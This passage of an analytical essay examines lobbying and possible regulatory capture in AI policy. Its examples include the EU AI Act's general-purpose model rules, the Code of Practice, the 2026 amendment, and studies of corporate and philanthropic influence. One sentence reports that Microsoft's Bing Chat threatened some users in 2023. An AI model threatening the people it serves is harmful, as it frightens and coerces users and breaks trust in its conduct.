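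Academics may not be as separate from business as the table implies. Parsons and Saz-Carranza, in *Coalition Building with Expertise*, used the consultation to measure how close academics' positions were to companies' positions, then looked for grants and joint publications linking the two groups. They conclude that lobbyists had captured some academics but not others. Similar views and a shared grant are weak evidence of capture, though, since companies may fund people who already agree with them.

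### The fight over general-purpose models in 2023

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks, and other companies build products on them. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, which worked badly for models that had none. In December 2022 the Council agreed to cover these models but postponed the detailed requirements.

American companies then lobbied Parliament heavily. Its members registered 287 meetings about the AI Act in 2023, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations, according to figures Wang takes from Corporate Europe Observatory and Parliament's records. Google and Microsoft were among the most frequent visitors. Despite this access, the companies did not get what they wanted. In June, Parliament adopted a stricter position than the Council's. It would require developers to test for risks, control the quality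 of their training data and disclose their use of copyrighted material, with no exemption for open-source models.

Two small European companies worked through their national governments instead. Mistral, founded only that April, had ready access to the French government. Cédric O, a shareholder and its head of public affairs, had been France's minister for digital affairs. He had supported stricter AI regulation in office but now argued against much of it. Aleph Alpha, a German company, met with members of the German government 12 times between June and November, including once with the chancellor. Its founder also attended a cabinet meeting.

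On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they opposed any binding rules for these models. Ten days later they proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators reached a deal in December, after a three-day final trilogue. All developers would have to meet basic transparency requirements, with exemptions for open-source models. Only the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would face further duties. The deal dropped or weakened many of Parliament's other demands, including outside audits.

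Wang credits the smaller firms with this softening and tests three explanations for their success. Better arguments do not explain it, because the smaller firms and the American companies all warned that strict rules would damage European competitiveness. The smaller firms may have seemed more credible because they were European, but Wang has only indirect evidence of that. The best-supported explanation is their privileged access to governments at home. This fits power dependence, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha could offer the prospect of a European rival to the American labs, and Google could not.

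The timing supports Wang, but it does not separate the small firms' influence from that of the large ones. SOMO gives more credit to Big Tech, noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft flew to Europe for high-level meetings. Wang found few records of large American companies lobbying national governments, but this may only mean that the records are incomplete. The December deal also looks more like Microsoft's position than Mistral's. In October Microsoft had suggested using computing power to single out the most advanced models for stricter rules, while the three governments wanted no binding rules. The deal was softer than Parliament's position but stricter than the Commission's original proposal, which had no special regime for these models.

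### The Code of Practice

The AI Act set out duties for developers in general terms and left the practical detail to a Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, NGOs and companies, could comment on successive drafts.

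Participants did not all have the same access. Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office invite model developers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. This was partly practical, since they knew most about how their models worked and the code needed their signatures, but it gave them a chance to bargain that most participants lacked.

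The final code, published in July 2025, did not give the developers everything they wanted. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to have outside evaluators test those models, with some exceptions. This provision partly restored an idea that negotiators had weakened in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

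### The amendment of 2025–26

The code did not end the lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. On 19 November the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

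Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

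The companies got about half of what they had asked for. The amendment moves the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but it does not pause the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. It also gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The official record shows how the institutions voted but not whose arguments persuaded the Commission. The Commission had another reason for delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

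The legislation also widened to cover other concerns, much as Carter's energy plan had. After a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, lawmakers banned AI systems that "undress" people without their consent. The final regulation also amends the EU's law on machinery, which the Commission had not proposed.

### More open and more closed than Heclo's model

At the start of the process, Brussels is more open than the networks Heclo described. A newcomer to a Washington network has to get noticed, whereas anyone can answer a Commission consultation, and hundreds of people could join the work on the code. Control also shifted as Heclo described. American companies failed to change Parliament's position in June 2023, France, Germany and Italy got only part of what they wanted that December, and the campaign for a pause was only half successful.

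AI policymaking in Brussels is more closed when the text is nearly final. Only negotiators from the three institutions take part in trilogues, and outsiders who want to influence the talks need a sympathetic government or member of Parliament. Debates in Heclo's networks are hard to end, but a trilogue deal usually ends the debate in Brussels, at least until the Commission proposes an amendment.

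These smaller groups were not policy communities, however. Mistral was a few months old when it gained influence, and the negotiators disagreed about whether binding rules should exist at all. The groups were also less closed than the US Commerce Department's talks with AI labs, because the resulting law was public and both Parliament and the Council had to vote on it.

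## Who has influence in such a network, and can it be captured?

An interest group can capture a policy without controlling the network of people who argue about it. It may only need to win over the officials who make one decision, such as whether a company can release an AI model, or to supply most of the information those officials use. Researchers who have looked for both in AI policy have found many attempts at influence, but much less evidence of their effects.

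Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry or another special interest. This is close to the definition in *Brainrot* (2026), an article on neglected AI risks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, a teachers' union that wins a new rule has captured policy even if the public benefits, so the narrower definition is more useful here.

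In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which those who supply information to regulators gain an advantage over them through its volume and technical complexity. AI regulators look especially vulnerable because they often have to ask companies how their models work.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a rule which suits one group does not by itself prove capture, and Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat the point in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. The group may have had the better argument, or officials may have agreed with it from the start. For example, the EU's 2023 deal on general-purpose models resembled Microsoft's suggestion, but Microsoft may not have caused it. A convincing case for capture would need evidence that a rule departed from the public interest and that the group was responsible. The camps in AI policy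 disagree about what the public interest requires, so it is hard to settle whether capture has occurred, even though it is easy to allege.

### Is anyone at the centre?

The classic attempt to find out who is at the centre of Washington lobbying is the American Bar Foundation's *The Hollow Core* (1993). Its researchers interviewed some 800 lobbyists, 300 officials and representatives of over 300 interest groups working on agriculture, energy, health or labour. Heinz, who co-wrote the book, later explained how the team mapped the lobbyists' connections in *Lawyers' Professional and Political Networks Compared* (2011).

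In 1983 and 1984, interviewers showed 776 lobbyists and lawyers a list of 72 prominent people in the same line of work and asked who on it would take the trouble to help them briefly without charging. The researchers then mapped the 72, placing two people close together if many of the same respondents knew both.

Anyone who brokered between opposing sides should have appeared near the middle of the map. The middle was empty, even though the list included Clark Clifford and Thomas Boggs, two of Washington's best-known lawyers. Political scientists call this structure a hollow core. Since few people work on both farming and health, the researchers also mapped each field separately, and still found no brokers. In labour policy, union and management representatives formed two columns with nobody between them.

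These results support Heclo's claim that no one is visibly in charge, but the maps left out government officials, who may have done the brokering themselves, as Heinz acknowledged. He had also worked on a study of criminal justice in Chicago that included officials, and its map had an empty centre too. This is some evidence that the empty centre wasn't just a result of leaving officials out, although a county's courts and police are very different from federal policymaking.

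Heinz found that some networks do have a core. Among lawyers for conservative causes, six people, including the former attorney general Edwin Meese, were in a position to connect business, religious and libertarian groups. A network can therefore lack a centre overall even when one side of it has a clear one. In AI policy, a large funder or investor could be central to its own camp but have little influence over the others.

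Two decades after *The Hollow Core*, LaPira, Thomas and Baumgartner (2014) analyzed 248,543 lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 in *The two worlds of lobbying*. The reports covered 32,700 lobbyists and 78 issue areas, and the study linked two areas when the same lobbyists worked on both. In a typical year, about eight areas formed a closely connected core. The federal budget, health, taxes and trade were in the core every year, and 66 areas were never in it.

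The two findings are compatible, and LaPira and colleagues called the earlier picture incomplete rather than wrong. *The Hollow Core* maps people, while LaPira and colleagues mapped policy subjects. Health policy can attract lobbyists from every side without any of them brokering between the others. Crowding may make a dominant lobbyist less likely, since each new group makes it harder for the rest to get attention.

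They also found that specialists tend to work on the peripheral subjects, where they can pursue obscure details with little public scrutiny. Capture is probably easier there because fewer opponents are watching. The Commerce Department's private talks with AI labs fit that description better than AI legislation, which is now too prominent. If companies have captured any part of AI policy, they are more likely to have done so in talks like these than in Congress.

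### Three studies of influence on AI policy

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts about how AI companies influence regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists the channels they identified, including setting the agenda, managing information, and influencing academics and the media. Another is "cultural capture through status", in which officials defer to people whose standing impresses them. Interviews are a good way to discover this kind of influence, because deference leaves no lobbying record, but they cannot show how often it changes a decision.

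Birhane and colleagues tried to count such channels. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and private meetings to sponsoring research, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

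The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of their own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. Coding also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels.

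The list is also broader than most definitions of capture. It includes ignoring existing laws, which was among the most common mechanisms. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced the regulator, even if enforcement is weak. Birhane and colleagues describe their work as a study of the forms capture takes, and they did not try to measure its effect on regulation. The articles cover only what journalists reported companies and officials doing, so unreported influence is missing.

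Tran and colleagues looked for information capture more directly, in the written comments that US agencies receive. Before making a rule, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them. The researchers collected comments on 40 federal dockets, which are files on a proposed rule or a request for information. They dropped duplicates and anything under two pages, which removed most comments from individuals and left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and adjusted for each comment's length.

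| Type of commenter | Citations, compared with a business comment of equal length | Number among the 38 heaviest self-citers |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many | 9 |
| Civil society | 2.3 times as many | 13 |
| Government | 2.2 times as many | 0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times as many | 6 |
| Business | – | 10 |
| Individual | 0.6 times as many | 0 |

Businesses' comments contain fewer citations than other commenters' do, which suggests that businesses were not overwhelming regulators with technical sources. Self-citations were concentrated among a small group, with 38 commenters from universities, civil society and business making 55 percent of them.

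However, citations are an imperfect measure of information. An AI lab can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and its advantage would come from knowing things nobody else knows. Businesses can also leave the formal argument to their trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did.

Tran and colleagues call the civil society groups "honest brokers" because the groups cited many kinds of source, which could give officials a wider range of options. That seems too generous, since a group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single position, and the researchers did not record what each comment recommended.

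They also could not test whether the citations had any effect, because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation. They cite a study of other rules that gives reason for doubt. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may sometimes discuss a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

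### Can a funder capture a network?

Groups other than AI companies could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists some whose economic interests AI may threaten, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Philanthropic funders are harder to classify, because they may have no business to protect.

The argument against foundations starts from the fellowships, think tanks and journalism they pay for. A foundation that funds enough of these can influence which problems the whole network takes seriously. It does not have to lobby for a particular bill, because the people it supports will brief politicians and later recruit one another. Heclo's theory makes this more worrying. If members form their interests by persuading one another, a funder that pays for much of the persuasion could have great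 influence without appearing to be in charge or answering to voters or customers.

The defense that a foundation does not profit from regulation as a company might is only partly convincing. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, had financial ties to Anthropic, and a funder with no money at stake can still steer policy away from the public interest out of sincere conviction.

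A better reply is that funders often choose people who already agree with them. If a researcher worried about AI causing human extinction before getting a grant, the grant did not create the worry, though it may have made the researcher more prominent. Funders also compete. Birhane's own research group, which is critical of the industry, has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and several other foundations, while investors pay for campaigns against regulation. This competition makes it harder for one donor to capture the whole network, but it doesn't help views that no wealthy donor wants to support.

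A September 2026 letter to Senate leaders shows how hard it is to tell persuasion from capture. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations asked for binding federal safety standards and independent evaluations of advanced models, and wanted states to keep the power to go further (ARI, 2026). The signatories included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, but also Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

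Common Cause and Consumer Reports are decades older than the AI safety movement, so their support suggests that the case for regulation has spread well beyond the people its main funders pay. They also signed a warning about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", which is the safety movement's language. They may have adopted it because the arguments and recent incidents convinced them, or because well-funded groups had already set the terms of the debate, and their signatures are consistent with both explanations.

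### Do the two parties use the same evidence?

Heclo expected members of an issue network to draw on the same information even when they disagreed. Across American policy, the two parties mostly do not share information in this way. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang of the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks use. Only 5 percent of those papers were cited by both partisan sides. The figure may be low partly because a paper cited in only one document cannot be shared between the sides.

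Think tanks also cite one another along political lines. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million documents that think tanks and government bodies produced between 1998 and 2021. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited their own side more than twice as often as the other. The division has grown, mainly because left-leaning think tanks have increasingly cited their own side. It was smaller among documents that cited scientific research, which fits Heclo's idea that specialists can share knowledge without sharing goals, although organisations that use research may have been less partisan to begin with.

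These findings are a problem for Heclo's argument, but they don't directly test it in AI policy, where the main disagreements often cut across the parties. The comments that Tran and colleagues studied offer a little evidence about AI. Preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 42 percent of the research citations. That share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers allowed for comment length and differences between organisations. Companies, universities and campaigners therefore seem to agree that a preprint can count as evidence, though they may not be reading the same ones.

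### Can specialists end the argument?

The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is the kind of debate Heclo expected specialists to have trouble closing. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had argued there was little scientific evidence of such harms. Seventeen researchers argued more generally that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to far-reaching policies.

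The main reply was *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which argued that companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to release it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Governments that wait for better evidence without requiring anyone to disclose it may wait a long time.

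Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because requirements to register models, commission outside risk assessments and report incidents would produce the missing evidence.

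This is a persuasive answer to people who want more information before they act. It is weaker against those who fear that reporting requirements will grow into heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that this can happen, but reply that it would happen because the new information had persuaded policymakers. They also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The tobacco example shows that companies can misuse such calls, but not that everyone who makes them is insincere, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating their opponents as a single group.

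More disclosure may not end the debate either, because people who disagree about how much evidence is enough could still disagree after reading many incident reports.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The content of the bills changed, however. In July, Jay Obernolte, who had once called licensing the wrong path, introduced the FRONTIER Act with members of both parties. It would have required independent audits and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

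*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on licensing by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and none of the three had become law.

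The delay fits Heclo's prediction, but it has other plausible causes. Two of the proposals had appeared only that week, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identifies President Trump's opposition to regulation as an obstacle.

States had meanwhile passed their own laws. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law drew on a report by academics he had asked for advice after the veto, so in this case another study helped to end the argument. In December 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act, the safety bill that Alex Bores had written.

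Specialists were still arguing when both states passed AI laws and when the EU passed the AI Act, so their disagreements alone do not explain why Congress has failed to pass a law. A likelier reason is that Trump opposed regulation, while both governors were eventually willing to sign a bill.
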